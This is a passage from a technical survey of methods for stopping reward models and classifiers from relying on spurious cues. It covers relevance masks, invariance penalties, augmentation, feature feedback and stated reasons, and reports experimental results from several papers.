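Naming irrelevant features can also remove a bias that all judges share, whereas an invariance penalty keeps it. People who tend to choose confident-sounding answers can still mark confidence as irrelevant if they realise that it sways them. The reward model will then predict their choices less accurately, as intended. But accuracy would fall in the same way if they had marked a relevant feature as irrelevant by mistake, so whoever trains the model has to decide whether to trust people's choices or their statements about what is irrelevant.

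### When a mistaken mask becomes visible

The mistake stays hidden only while size and colour are perfectly correlated. Suppose the larger box is red in 95% of comparisons and blue in the other 5%, and the person still picks the larger box 90% of the time. A model that uses only size predicts 90% of the choices. A model that uses only colour predicts 86%, because it is right 90% of the time when the larger box is red and 10% of the time when it is blue. Its lowest attainable loss is 0.405, up from 0.325 under perfect correlation.

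A gap of four percentage points between the size model's accuracy and the colour model's is easy to miss in 100 held-out comparisons, where chance alone shifts the accuracy by about three points. The gap should be clear in 1,000 comparisons, particularly to someone who looks at the 50 or so where the two models disagree, because the size model agrees with the person in about 45 of them and the colour model in about 5.

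The exceptions also allow the data to counteract a mistaken mask during training. When size is wrongly named, the choices move w_s away from zero only if λ is below about 0.3. Above that value, the penalty keeps w_s at zero and the model ignores size completely. This is an argument for soft penalties. Ross and colleagues preferred them to deleting inputs because human masks may be imprecise, and in *Masked IRL* the soft version handled faulty masks better. But a soft penalty has this advantage only if the data contain some exceptions. When the cues are perfectly correlated, even a tiny λ gives the mistaken mask its full effect, and this is also when people's information is needed most.

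### Randomising the cue

Repainting the boxes leads to the same weights as naming colour, but without a λ to choose. Suppose a program swaps the two colours in a random half of the comparisons and keeps the person's choices. The reward difference between the larger and the smaller box is then 2(w_s + w_c) in one half and 2(w_s − w_c) in the other. The best fit makes both equal to ln 9, which is possible only with w_s = 1.10 and w_c = 0.

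A program that swapped the sizes and kept the choices would give w_s = 0 and w_c = 1.10 by the same argument. The resulting model's loss on ordinary held-out comparisons would again be identical. Choosing the wrong transformation therefore carries the same risk as filling in a mask wrongly.

The two methods can give different results for non-linear reward models. The noise in *Masked IRL* would move a colour value of −1 to somewhere between −1 and 0, and a value of +1 to somewhere between 1 and 2. A reward that changes only between 0 and 1 would incur no penalty and could still favour red boxes. A penalty on slopes can also miss this dependence on colour, because it measures slopes only at the training examples. Repainting detects it by testing the model on both actual colours. Repainting can also work on camera images, in which no single input stands for colour. The noise and slope penalties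 probably have less of this problem with inputs such as positions, which take many values in the training data.

### When an altered picture can replace an experiment

The cleanest way to break a correlation would be an experiment: put cows and camels on grass or sand at random and photograph them. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, work out when altering existing photographs does the same job. In their causal model a hidden factor, such as the country, influences both the animal and the landscape. The landscape determines some features of the image, h_d, such as background colour, and the animal determines others, h_y, such as shape. A process f turns both sets into the image. An augmentation simulates the experiment if

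aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y)

The term do(h_d) describes an experiment in which someone sets the landscape features at random, regardless of what they would otherwise have been. The left side is the altered photograph, and the right side is the photograph the camera would have taken after the change. If the two agree, the augmented data look like data from that experiment, and the landscape no longer predicts the animal.

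A transformation can fail this condition by doing too little, as when a program repaints the box but leaves its red reflection on the table, or by doing too much, as when it blurs the edges that show the size. Ilse and colleagues tested both faults in a simulated linear problem with five cue inputs and five intended ones. Adding strong noise to all five cue inputs lowered the error to that of a model given only the intended inputs. Adding noise to intended inputs as well raised the error, but the result was still better than ordinary training as long as at least three cue inputs received noise. An imperfect transformation can therefore be worth using, though whether it helps will depend on the problem.

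A transformation that preserves the label can still lower accuracy. A photograph of a horse still shows a horse after rotation, yet random rotations sharply lowered accuracy on a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Ilse and colleagues attribute the drop to the usual upright posture of animals and people, which helps a classifier recognise them.

They also automate part of the choice. Their procedure tries ten common transformations one at a time and keeps those that leave a classifier least able to tell which environment an image came from. People still supply the list and the environment labels. The causal model also implies a weakness in this criterion. Because the animal and the environment are correlated, a transformation that destroyed the animal's shape would make the environment harder to guess too. The researchers acknowledge that in practice there is usually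 no way to check that a transformation altered all the cue features and nothing else.

When the labels are preferences, the augmented copy reuses the person's choice between the original boxes, although the person never compared the repainted ones. This is harmless if colour didn't affect the choice, but if the person did care about colour, the copy overrides that preference, just as a mask would.

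### Asking what separates two examples

With masks, people have to judge every input, which is hard when there are thousands. In 2018, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues proposed in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* that people be asked a smaller question, and only when the learner makes a mistake. Each round goes as follows.

1. A new example arrives, say a seahorse.
2. The learner predicts a label and cites an earlier example with that label: a seahorse is a mammal, like a horse.
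3. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label, fish, and one feature that the new example has and the cited one lacks: it lives in water.

The theory assumes that the examples fall into m groups, such as land mammals and bony fish, each with a single label. For any two groups with different labels, some feature must be true of everything in the first and false of everything in the second. Living in water can therefore distinguish bony fish from land mammals, even though it doesn't separate all fish from all mammals, since whales live in water too.

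The learner keeps a list of rules. Each rule starts from one example and gains a condition whenever it leads to a mistake, so the rule for horses gains "does not live in water". If the teacher is always right, there is at most one rule per group, and each rule gains at most one condition for every other group. With m groups, the learner therefore makes at most m² mistakes, regardless of the order of the examples. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) proved that no algorithm can improve on this order of growth.

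The bound does not depend on the number of available features, which may be infinite. The rules can include a cue only if the teacher has named it. Because the bound holds for any order of examples, it covers the case where large blue boxes appear after thousands of large red ones. However, the guarantee requires the teacher to keep correcting the learner during use.

Naming one feature can rule out more cues than any finite number of labels can. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives an example in which every object has an endless list of yes-or-no properties and a single unknown property decides the label. However many labels the learner has seen, infinitely many properties still fit them, so the tie between size and colour becomes a tie among infinitely many cues. An adversary can always present an object on which these properties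 disagree, and so force a mistake in every round. With feature feedback, the learner predicts "no" until its first mistake, when the teacher names the deciding property, and it makes no mistakes after that.

### What wrong answers cost

Dasgupta and Sabato allow the teacher to be wrong in a limited number of rounds, which they call exceptions. An exception may be a slip or an odd case, such as a platypus, that fits none of the groups. The learner can spot some errors at once, such as a named feature that doesn't separate the two examples. It can't immediately spot a feature that separates the two examples but not their groups. "Because it is red" is such an error. It passes the only available check because it is true of the large red box and false of the small blue one.

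The robust algorithms handle errors by deleting rules that have become too long. A sound rule needs at most m − 1 conditions, so a rule with m conditions must contain an error or come from one. Treating every answer as correct and adding groups to fit the exceptions does not work, because the number of extra groups can grow with the number of features.

*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) uses this idea to prove a bound of m(m − 1) + mk mistakes for m groups and k exceptions. With 10 groups and 20 exceptions, the bound is 290 mistakes, compared with 90 for a perfect teacher. Dasgupta and Sabato's earlier bound is 6,330 if the exceptions may all resemble each other. If every group has its own label, Sabato's bound is 2m(m − 1) + 6k, so each exception adds six to the bound regardless of the number of groups.

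When examples arrive at random and a fixed share of them are exceptions, the share of mistakes can eventually fall to the share of exceptions, but the algorithm that achieves this is too slow for practical use. The simple algorithm guarantees only that the mistake rate will eventually be at most m times the exception rate, where m is the number of groups. With 10 groups and 2% exceptions, that limit is 20%.

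Other kinds of feature feedback can be more fragile. Bar Oz and colleagues show that if a problem takes at most d mistakes to learn with a perfect teacher, it takes at most (k + 1)d + k when k rounds are wrong. They also construct problems where almost that many mistakes are unavoidable, so a single wrong round can add about as many mistakes as learning everything again. In these problems, the useful information is spread over d answers about the same cited example, and fewer than d answers reveal nothing. If that example came with a wrong label, the learner finds out only after d wasted mistakes. When a learner uses labels alone, each wrong label adds little more than one mistake if there are many wrong labels. Richer feedback can thus make a learner much faster but also more dependent on correct answers.

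All of these bounds grow with the number of wrong answers, so they are useful against occasional errors but give little protection against a teacher who names colour every time. If size and colour are perfectly correlated in the examples, that teacher's answers are consistent, and the learner makes the same undetectable error as the reward model with the mistaken mask.

### Features that matter only in some contexts

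Unlike the features discussed so far, some are relevant only in certain contexts. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from driving. If the car in the next lane slows down, it may be about to turn left, and a driver who is going straight on should ignore it. At a pedestrian crossing, the same braking may be the only evidence of a pedestrian hidden behind that car. A mask that removes the neighbouring car's speed everywhere is dangerous at the crossing, and one that keeps it everywhere can cause needless braking.

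In their method, people mark which features matter in a small share of the training examples, and a model learns to predict these marks for any input. The features predicted to be irrelevant are then set to zero or replaced with noise, and a second model makes the prediction from what remains. This filtering continues after deployment, so the permitted features can change from one moment to the next.

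Ghosal and colleagues analyse a problem with two contexts. One feature has the same relation to the label in both. A second feature is more reliable than the first in context 1, but in context 2 it is noisy and its relation to the label is reversed. The table applies their formulas to a case where the first feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy. The second feature has a quarter of the first's noise variance in context 1 and four times as much in context 2. Training data are unlimited, and nearly all come from context 1. The first stage of the two-stage method is always right here, and the method sets the ignored feature to zero.

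| Method | Accuracy in context 1 | Accuracy in context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 98.7% | 35.5% |
| IRM with the contexts as environments | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Training for the worst context | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| A separate classifier for each context | 98.7% | 86.8% |
| Two-stage method | 98.7% | 84.1% |

IRM works as intended here, but its penalty discards the second feature because that feature's relation to the label varies, even in the context where it is the best predictor. Separate classifiers for each context do best with unlimited data, but the one for the rare context has few examples to learn from. If 1% of the data come from context 2, that classifier's error bound is about ten times worse than that of the two-stage method, which learns the shared feature from both contexts.

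The theorem's guarantee for the two-stage method is lower than the table's figures. For context 2 it is only 54.9% in this case, because the theorem allows for the ignored feature's noise to stay in the prediction. The guarantee is also proportional to the first stage's accuracy, so if that stage is right 90% of the time, the guarantee for context 1 drops from 98.7% to 88.9%.

In experiments, the method did well with few annotations. One test used bird photographs in which the background is a misleading cue, but 5% of the birds were blurred and cropped so that the background became useful. Worst-group accuracy was 67% with ordinary training and 72.8% with the two-stage method, which had feature annotations for 10% of the images. Training for the worst group in each context reached 73%, but it needed context labels for every image. In a simulated driving task with a noisy speed reading, where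 the agent needed its previous action only some of the time, the two-stage method scored −139.5 and the best alternative −170.4 (higher is better).

The most realistic test used recorded traffic from Waymo, a self-driving car company, with labels from people who marked which other road users mattered to the driver. The first stage predicted these labels with 84.9% accuracy. The error in forecasting the car's path fell from 0.817 with standard training to 0.774. Altering only the scenes that people had labelled gave an error of 0.801, so much of the gain came from extending their judgements to the remaining data. However, the test scenes excluded all the supposedly irrelevant road users, so the result shows that the model had learned to forecast the car's path without them but doesn't establish whether people were right to dismiss them.

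The first stage can also pick up a correlated cue. If every annotated crossing is in a city centre, the model may learn that the neighbouring car matters wherever there are tall buildings. The original ambiguity then applies to what makes a feature relevant, and people would have to annotate examples from contexts varied enough to resolve it.

A feature's relevance can also vary by degree. A robot arm can pass directly over a cold stove, should keep some distance from a warm one, and should stay well away from a hot one. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, replace the on/off mask with a learned adjustment of each feature that depends on the rest of the situation. To train it, they show a person two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, such as its distance from the stove. The person can also answer that the two are equal. When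 the stove is off, that is the right answer at any distance, and it trains the model to treat all distances alike. The person has to know the feature and recognise when the robot respects it, but doesn't have to explain that distance matters because of heat. The model can learn that from the answers, provided that the situations vary heat independently of everything else.

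## Experiments with invariance penalties

Experiments can show whether training on limited data finds the predictors that the theorems describe. In most tests of invariance penalties, researchers added a cue of known strength, made it agree with the label more often in one training environment than in another, and reversed its correlation with the label in the test data.

### Early tests on digits and sentence pairs

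*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared IRM with ordinary training (ERM) on four versions of the coloured-digit problem. A network sorts handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), and each version links colour to the label differently.

- *Covariate shift.* Every label is correct. The researchers coloured the digits at random and then kept mostly the images whose colour matched the label.
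- *Colour from label.* They flipped a quarter of the labels and then gave each digit a colour that usually matched its final label. This is the original version by Arjovsky and colleagues.
- *Confounding.* They flipped a quarter of the labels, and the colour usually showed whether a label was one of the flipped ones.
- *Hybrid.* Colour followed the final label in 80% of the images and the flip in the rest.

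In every version, the pattern held 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test data. The table gives the test error in per cent.

| Version | ERM, 5,000 examples | IRM, 5,000 examples | ERM, 60,000 examples | IRM, 60,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 23.9 | 28.9 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| Colour from label | 75.2 | 74.9 | 72.0 | 32.8 |
| Confounding | 67.9 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 44.9 |
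| Hybrid | 62.9 | 61.1 | 59.7 | 32.8 |

The penalty did not help under covariate shift. Shape always gives the right label in that version, so ordinary training learns to use it after seeing enough images with a misleading colour. Ahuja and colleagues prove that both methods approach the same solution in such cases and need similar amounts of data. They suggest that many datasets labelled by people are of this kind. People also label preference data, so a penalty may help less there than one would expect from the other three versions.

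In those three versions IRM had a large advantage with 60,000 examples but almost none with 5,000. Confounding was the hardest case, with an error of 0.45 for IRM and roughly 0.7 for ERM. Guessing would give 0.5, and a model that used only shape would give 0.25. Colour alone does not predict the label in this version, because flips are about equally common among low and high digits. It helps only when combined with shape, because a model can then use it to undo most of the flips. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking each feature's own correlation with the label in every environment, but that check would find no correlation for colour here.

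In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* (2021), Dranker, He and Belinkov tested IRM on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In a toy version with "sentences" of one or two letters, IRM got every answer right when the cue was reversed, while ERM got every answer wrong.

They then trained BERT, a language model, on about 550,000 real sentence pairs. A marker in front of the second sentence agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When the marker was always wrong, accuracy was 79.2% with ERM and 83.5% with IRM. A model trained without markers reached 88.9%, so the IRM penalty recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the markers.

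The gains were even smaller for cues already in the data, such as negation words, which tend to go with the label "contradiction". The researchers trained a separate model on the second sentence alone to find the pairs where such cues help or mislead. IRM raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.1% on pairs where the cues misled, but lowered it from 97.4% to 91.4% where they helped and by about two points on pairs without a strong cue. IRM did no better than ERM on two outside test sets built to expose shortcuts.

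IRM tended to beat ERM only when the cue was common and strong and the dataset was large. On natural cues with less data, ERM usually did better. IRM's results also varied a lot with the random seed. Some runs collapsed into a model that did little better than guessing even on its own training data, so this failure is at least easy to notice without shifted data. It resembles the collapse to zero that Kamath and colleagues had derived for large penalty weights.

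### Three kinds of shortcut in text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports much larger gains for text, though in a simpler setting. It covers three tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and distinguishing thriller plots from romance plots. The researchers kept DistilBERT, a small language model, frozen and trained only a linear layer on top of it, so ERM and IRM adjusted the same parameters. Each task had two training environments and three versions of the cue.

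- *Label-generated.* The researchers inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before every common function word. It matched the label 70% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other and never in the test data. They also flipped 20% of the training labels so that the text would not be too reliable a guide.
- *Confounding.* A hidden variable pulled the recorded label towards one class and also determined the inserted word. The word misreported this variable 1% of the time in one environment, 10% in the other and always in the test data.
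- *Selection.* The researchers inserted nothing. They chose texts so that an existing property went with the label in 70% of one environment, 90% of the other and none of the test data. The property was the star rating for book reviews and the length of the text for the other two tasks.

The table shows shifted accuracy in per cent, with ERM first and IRM second.

| Cue | Book reviews | News topics | Film plots |
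|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 points. On data like the training data it lost 2 to 12 points, because it stopped using a cue that still worked there. The researchers also varied the gap between the two environments. With no gap, IRM behaved like ERM. Even a small gap often produced some improvement, which tended to grow with the gap, as the theory of environment diversity predicts.

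IRM's gains over ERM depended on how reliable the text was compared with the cue. In the search for a good penalty weight, ERM reached 80.7% accuracy and IRM 73.3% on the news task with a label-generated cue and no flipped labels, at the weight the study later used. With 20% of the labels flipped, ERM reached 41.0% and IRM 80.2%. In the confounding part of the search, ERM beat IRM at every weight and noise level, which contradicts the study's written claim that IRM consistently won. ERM's accuracy there was 74% to 88%, far higher than in the main confounding experiments, so the cue probably did much less harm in the search.

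Two further tests used less artificial cues. In one, the model read a short biography and chose between a mostly male and a mostly female profession. The researchers resampled the biographies so that the person's gender was typical of the profession in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other and none in the test data. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy on the shifted test data rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. ERM relied on gender most when the professions were similar and the rest of the text was less useful. Its accuracy averaged 28.3% for five similar pairs and 58.4% for five dissimilar ones. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM improved accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing.

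In the other test, the researchers replaced a name in 5% of the training film reviews with Morgan Freeman or Adam Sandler. Freeman went with positive reviews and Sandler with negative ones, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. They then tested each review in its original form, with the fitting name, and with the misleading name. These versions come close to a set of counterfactual pairs. ERM's accuracy was 87.0% with the fitting name and 57.4% with the misleading one. IRM with a penalty weight of 100 narrowed the gap, with accuracies of 72.6% and 67.1%, but its accuracy on the original reviews was 71.6%, compared with 75.9% for ERM.

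The result was worse than even the narrower gap suggests. Putting Freeman into a negative review still lowered IRM's accuracy by 14.8 points, while putting Sandler into a positive one raised it by 5.1 points. The penalty had overcorrected, so Sandler's name now counted slightly in favour of a positive review. At a penalty weight of 75, the effect of Sandler's name was almost zero, but Freeman's still lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. None of the weights tried removed both effects, possibly because the language model already associated the two names with different things.

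### Demonstrators as environments

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) applies the penalty to inverse reinforcement learning and treats each demonstrator's recordings as one environment. If several people pursue the same goal by different routes, each route's features will be common in one person's data and rare in another's, while progress towards the goal will appear in everyone's.

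For maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, they show that the IRM penalty for demonstrator e takes a simple form:

‖ average features in e's demonstrations − average features expected under the learned reward ‖²

Suppose two demonstrators both reach the goal, one always by an upper path and the other by a lower one. A feature for reaching the goal averages 1 in both sets of recordings, so its penalty is zero under a reward that leads to the goal. A feature for the upper path averages 1 in one set and 0 in the other. The learned reward implies a single expected average for this feature, and the best compromise, 0.5, leaves a penalty of 0.25 for each demonstrator. Training can reduce the penalty further only by changing the features so that they no longer distinguish the two paths.

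The first experiment used a small grid that an agent crosses from the bottom left to the top right. Three groups of demonstrators took three different paths, and one group supplied most of the recordings. Without the penalty, the learned reward fitted the recorded paths too closely. With the penalty, the reward reflected all three paths and gave more useful guidance towards the goal. In a second grid with five horizontal routes, the penalty recovered a reward that rose towards the goal on the right, while a smoothness penalty did not. The evidence in both cases is visual, in the form of maps of the learned reward.

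The second experiment used five simulated walking robots with ten demonstrations each. A classifier learned to tell the demonstrations from the current policy's behaviour, and its output served as the reward. The penalty applied to the classifier's loss for each demonstrator. Ovinnikov and colleagues then changed the simulated physics and trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward. The table shows the true return for AIRL, a reward-learning algorithm, after they altered the robots' body mass.

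| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

With two other algorithms, the invariance penalty had the highest average on all five robots, though results often varied widely between runs. For the walker, the hopper and the half-cheetah, the smoothness penalty alone produced most or all of the improvement in the table. That penalty needs no environments, so comparing demonstrators can explain only part of the gain.

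The method assumes that the demonstrators share a goal and that their differences are irrelevant to it. Neither experiment tests this assumption. In the grids, all demonstrators had the same destination by design. In the walking tasks, the demonstrators were trained policies with random noise added to some of their actions, so they differed by chance and had no conflicting goals.

When demonstrators' goals do conflict, the penalty works as it did for the two paths. In the example of the robot carrying a coffee mug past a laptop, one demonstrator might keep the mug away from the laptop while another doesn't. The feature "away from the laptop" would then average 1 for the first person and 0 for the second, so the penalty would suppress it as it did the upper path, even if the robot should protect the laptop. A habit that both people share, such as always passing the table on the left, isn't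 penalized. It's impossible to tell from the recordings which disagreements are about style and which are about the goal, so someone has to decide that before using demonstrators as environments.

### Reward models with identifiability guarantees

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, state a similar assumption precisely for people who rate text. In their model, each person's reward is a weighted sum of underlying features plus noise. The intended features are identifiable without any record of the cues if every person uses all the intended features and no cue is common to everyone. The careless demonstrator violates the first condition, and the shared habit violates the second. Ng and colleagues call both conditions necessary. Their theorem also requires enough variety in the texts and in people's weights. They give no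 experiment for this version.

The version they did test requires measuring the cue, such as an answer's length or the presence of a certain phrase. One network compresses each text into two sets of numbers, and a second network is trained to reconstruct the text from both. Training pushes one set to be statistically independent of the measured cue, and the reward model receives only that set. According to the theorem, under its assumptions and with unlimited data, this set holds all the information independent of the cue and nothing else.

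In a test on flattery, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." mostly to preferred answers in the training data and varied the pattern in the test data. The method's lowest accuracy across the test conditions was 0.63, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary reward model and 0.54 for an earlier method that also penalises dependence on the cue. In a test on shoe reviews, where the positive training reviews all mentioned colour and the negative ones all mentioned size, the lowest accuracies were 0.60, 0.31 and 0.34 respectively. Random scoring got 0.49 in both tests, so the method prevented most of the harm from the cues but left a rather weak reward model.

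Requiring independence from the cue also removes good features that correlate with it. For example, thorough answers tend to be long, so a model made independent of length would lose some information about thoroughness. In the original box data, size and colour always go together, so the method would discard both. This version is also closer to feature feedback than to an automatic criterion, because someone has to name and measure the cue.

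### Inferring the environments

Other methods try to divide a pooled dataset into environments automatically. The pooled data alone can't determine the right division, so these methods add an assumption about which features a network learns first.

Elliot Creager, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and Richard Zemel published one such method, EIIL, in 2021. As Le, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025) describe it in *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*, EIIL starts with an ordinary model from an early stage of training, when the model is likely to rely on an easy cue. It then assigns the examples to environments to maximize this model's IRM penalty. Finally, it trains a new model with IRM on those environments.

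The pooled shape-and-colour data show why the reference model has to be biased. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of these examples and shape in 75%. If the reference model uses only colour, the division will roughly separate the examples where colour is right from those where it is wrong. Colour then agrees with the label 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both, so IRM excludes colour. But if the reference model uses only shape, shape agrees 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, while colour agrees 85% of the time in both, so IRM excludes the intended feature and keeps the cue.

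Le and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a model from an early stage of training. They train an ordinary network on coloured digits and sort the images into eight clusters by the network's internal representation. The clusters match colour almost perfectly (99.99%) and the label less well (85%). Within each cluster, colour misleads for the images with the less common label. One environment consists of these images, and the other combines them with an equal number of typical images.

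Training with IRM on these two environments gave a shifted accuracy of 68.0%, compared with 68.4% for EIIL, 66.9% for IRM with the true environments, and 16.9% for ERM on the original data. ERM trained on only the second, balanced environment reached 65.7%, so finding the exceptions accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the penalty added about two points.

The clustering method still requires a network whose clusters follow the cue more closely than the intended feature, and data that contain exceptions to the correlation. Le and colleagues introduce the problem with skin photographs in which almost half of the benign cases and none of the malignant cases show a coloured patch. A cluster of photographs with patches would contain only benign cases, so their method would find no exceptions there. They tested it only on coloured digits, where exceptions are plentiful.

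### Environments, penalty weights and validation data

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew the cue and built the environments around it. This can use up a lot of data. To control how common and how strong the natural cues were, Dranker and colleagues cut one training set from about 305,000 sentence pairs to as few as 134,000 and another from 245,000 to 87,000, although IRM did worst on small datasets. The choice of environments also strongly affects the result. When Le and colleagues built two environments by hand in which colour agreed with the label 10% and 90% of the time, IRM reached about 73% on the shifted digits, the same as a model trained on grey images. Recording who made each comparison would take much less work, but the cue might not vary from person to person.

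The penalty weight needs tuning for each problem. The 2026 text study used a weight of 100 for the planted words and 1,000 for the biographies. With the actors' names, a weight of 10 gave the best overall accuracy. Ovinnikov and colleagues found that the best weight differed from robot to robot, and they see the lack of an automatic way to choose it as the method's main limitation.

Ordinary validation data are a poor guide for choosing the penalty weight. IRM scored below ERM on such data in all nine planted text experiments, so anyone who picked the weight by ordinary accuracy would have chosen no penalty. The text study instead picked its weight by accuracy on shifted data. Ovinnikov and colleagues reported the weights that gave the highest true return, which nobody can measure when the true reward is unknown. Ahuja and colleagues chose the weight without shifted data, but for the coloured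 digits they considered only weights of 10,000 or more, so their procedure could not have chosen no penalty.

Building a shifted validation set usually requires knowing which cue to reverse, and someone who knows that can also mark the cue as irrelevant or randomise it. The penalty is more useful when people suspect that their data sources contain different cues but don't know what the cues are. In that case, however, they have no shifted data for choosing the penalty's weight.

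## Experiments that give reward learners feature information

People's knowledge of which features matter helps a reward learner only if it comes in a form that training can use. Earlier methods asked people to demonstrate a single feature, to judge which behaviours are similar, or to say what decided a choice. More recent methods start from ordinary sentences.

### Earlier ways of teaching features

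In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues had people teach a robot arm one feature at a time. To teach closeness to a laptop, a person holds the arm directly above the laptop and then moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The main assumption is that the feature falls steadily along this path, so every earlier position should score higher than every later one. A path of 31 positions, about the average in their experiments, yields 465 ordered pairs. A small network learns the feature from these pairs, and the person then gives a few demonstrations or corrections to show how the features combine into a reward.

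When an expert did the teaching, the method recovered the true reward more closely than a deep network trained on demonstrations, even though each demonstration had about twice as many recorded positions. Twelve novices, who moved a simulated arm with a mouse, also taught recognisable features, but the benefit for the final reward was less clear. The arm's position and orientation were still correlated in the raw data, which made training on both so difficult that the researchers in effect filled in a relevance mask by hand, giving the network only positions for some features and only orientations for others.

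People can't always break down what they care about into separate features. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore showed people three trajectories and asked which two were most similar. Training moves the network's representations of those two closer together and pushes the third away. Suppose the trajectories show a robot picking up a large red box, a large blue box and a small red box. Someone who cares about size would pair the two large boxes without naming size or color. The method might help with features that people can perceive but can't put into words.

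In simulation, a program answered up to 1,000 of these questions using four true features. The resulting representations made new preferences easier to learn than the alternatives did. Representations trained on preferences were often worse than those of a random, untrained network, probably because they encoded features that only correlated with the training preferences.

The gain was much smaller with real people. Ten participants each answered 100 questions about a task with two relevant features, the distances to a table and to a laptop. The representation trained on their answers was about twice as good at predicting these features as a random one, and it improved predictions of their preferences by a modest but statistically significant amount. Some participants found it hard to decide which trajectories were alike when both distances changed. The researchers had told them beforehand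 which two features to consider, so the study doesn't show that similarity judgements can reveal features nobody has thought of.

### Turning a reason into new comparisons

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people three things about a pair of mushrooms: which they preferred overall, which they preferred on each feature (such as colour or smell), and which features decided their choice. A program then treated every unmentioned feature as irrelevant to that comparison. It swapped the feature's values between the two mushrooms and kept the person's answer.

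In the box example, the reason "because it is larger" would turn a comparison between a large red box and a small blue one into a second comparison, between a large blue box and a small red one, with the larger box still preferred. The original data lacked this second comparison. Swapping the colors has the same effect as repainting the boxes, except that the person's reason determines what to repaint. The number of possible swaps grows quickly with the number of unmentioned features that differ. If a person mentions one of six features and the mushrooms differ in the other five, there are 31 possible swaps.

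With simulated answers, the method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning, and the advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 converted people's written descriptions of what they wanted into relevance masks. The comparisons in the mushroom task were random, so these results show that the method learns faster, not that it protects against a strong correlation.

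Thirty-six people then took part in a mushroom study, 12 for each form of question. Their answers gave results similar to the simulated ones. However, the researchers had given them the reward function and trained them to score each mushroom with it. The study therefore tested whether people can communicate a reward they already know, not whether they know what drives their own choices.

People who answered both comparison and feature-by-feature questions reported significantly more frustration and took significantly longer than people who only compared mushrooms. People who answered those same questions and also described the important features showed no significant increase in either. This is odd, since they had more to do, and with 12 people per group the difference may be due to chance. Swapping also requires features that a program can exchange cleanly, which Peng and colleagues note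 would be hard for something like the toxicity of a text.

### How ReCouPLe uses a stated reason

Hwang and colleagues developed ReCouPLe for the box problem and tested it on the coloured cubes. It works directly from the wording of a reason, so it needs no list of features to swap.

1. A frozen language model converts the task description, such as "pick up the larger cube", into a vector θ, which is a list of numbers. It converts the reason, "the cube is larger", into another vector, ψ.
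2. A trainable network converts each trajectory into a vector φ of the same length. The trajectory's reward is the inner product φ·θ.
3. The method splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

4. The reward splits in the same way, into an aligned part r∥ = φ∥·θ and an orthogonal part r⊥ = φ⊥·θ.
5. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to r∥ alone, so the aligned part has to explain the person's choice.
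6. A further term penalises (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))², so the orthogonal part can't help to explain it.

Another term stops the aligned part from taking over the whole reward, since a task usually involves more than the stated reason.

For example, let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the network represents the preferred trajectory as (2, 1) and the rejected one as (0, 1). Their rewards are 2.0 and 0.8. The whole difference of 1.2 comes from the aligned parts, since the orthogonal parts are equal at 0.8. If the network instead represents the preferred trajectory as (0, 2.5), the rewards are still 2.0 and 0.8, so ordinary preference training would give both solutions the same loss of 0.26. In ReCouPLe, the second solution has a higher loss of 0.69 because the aligned parts are tied at zero, and its orthogonal parts differ by 1.2, which adds a penalty of 1.44 before weighting.

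Hwang and colleagues also tested a looser version, which only encourages the difference in the aligned part to be larger than the difference in the orthogonal part. They recommend the strict version when the same few reasons explain nearly all choices and the compared trajectories are otherwise alike. The looser version suits data with many different reasons and messier trajectories.

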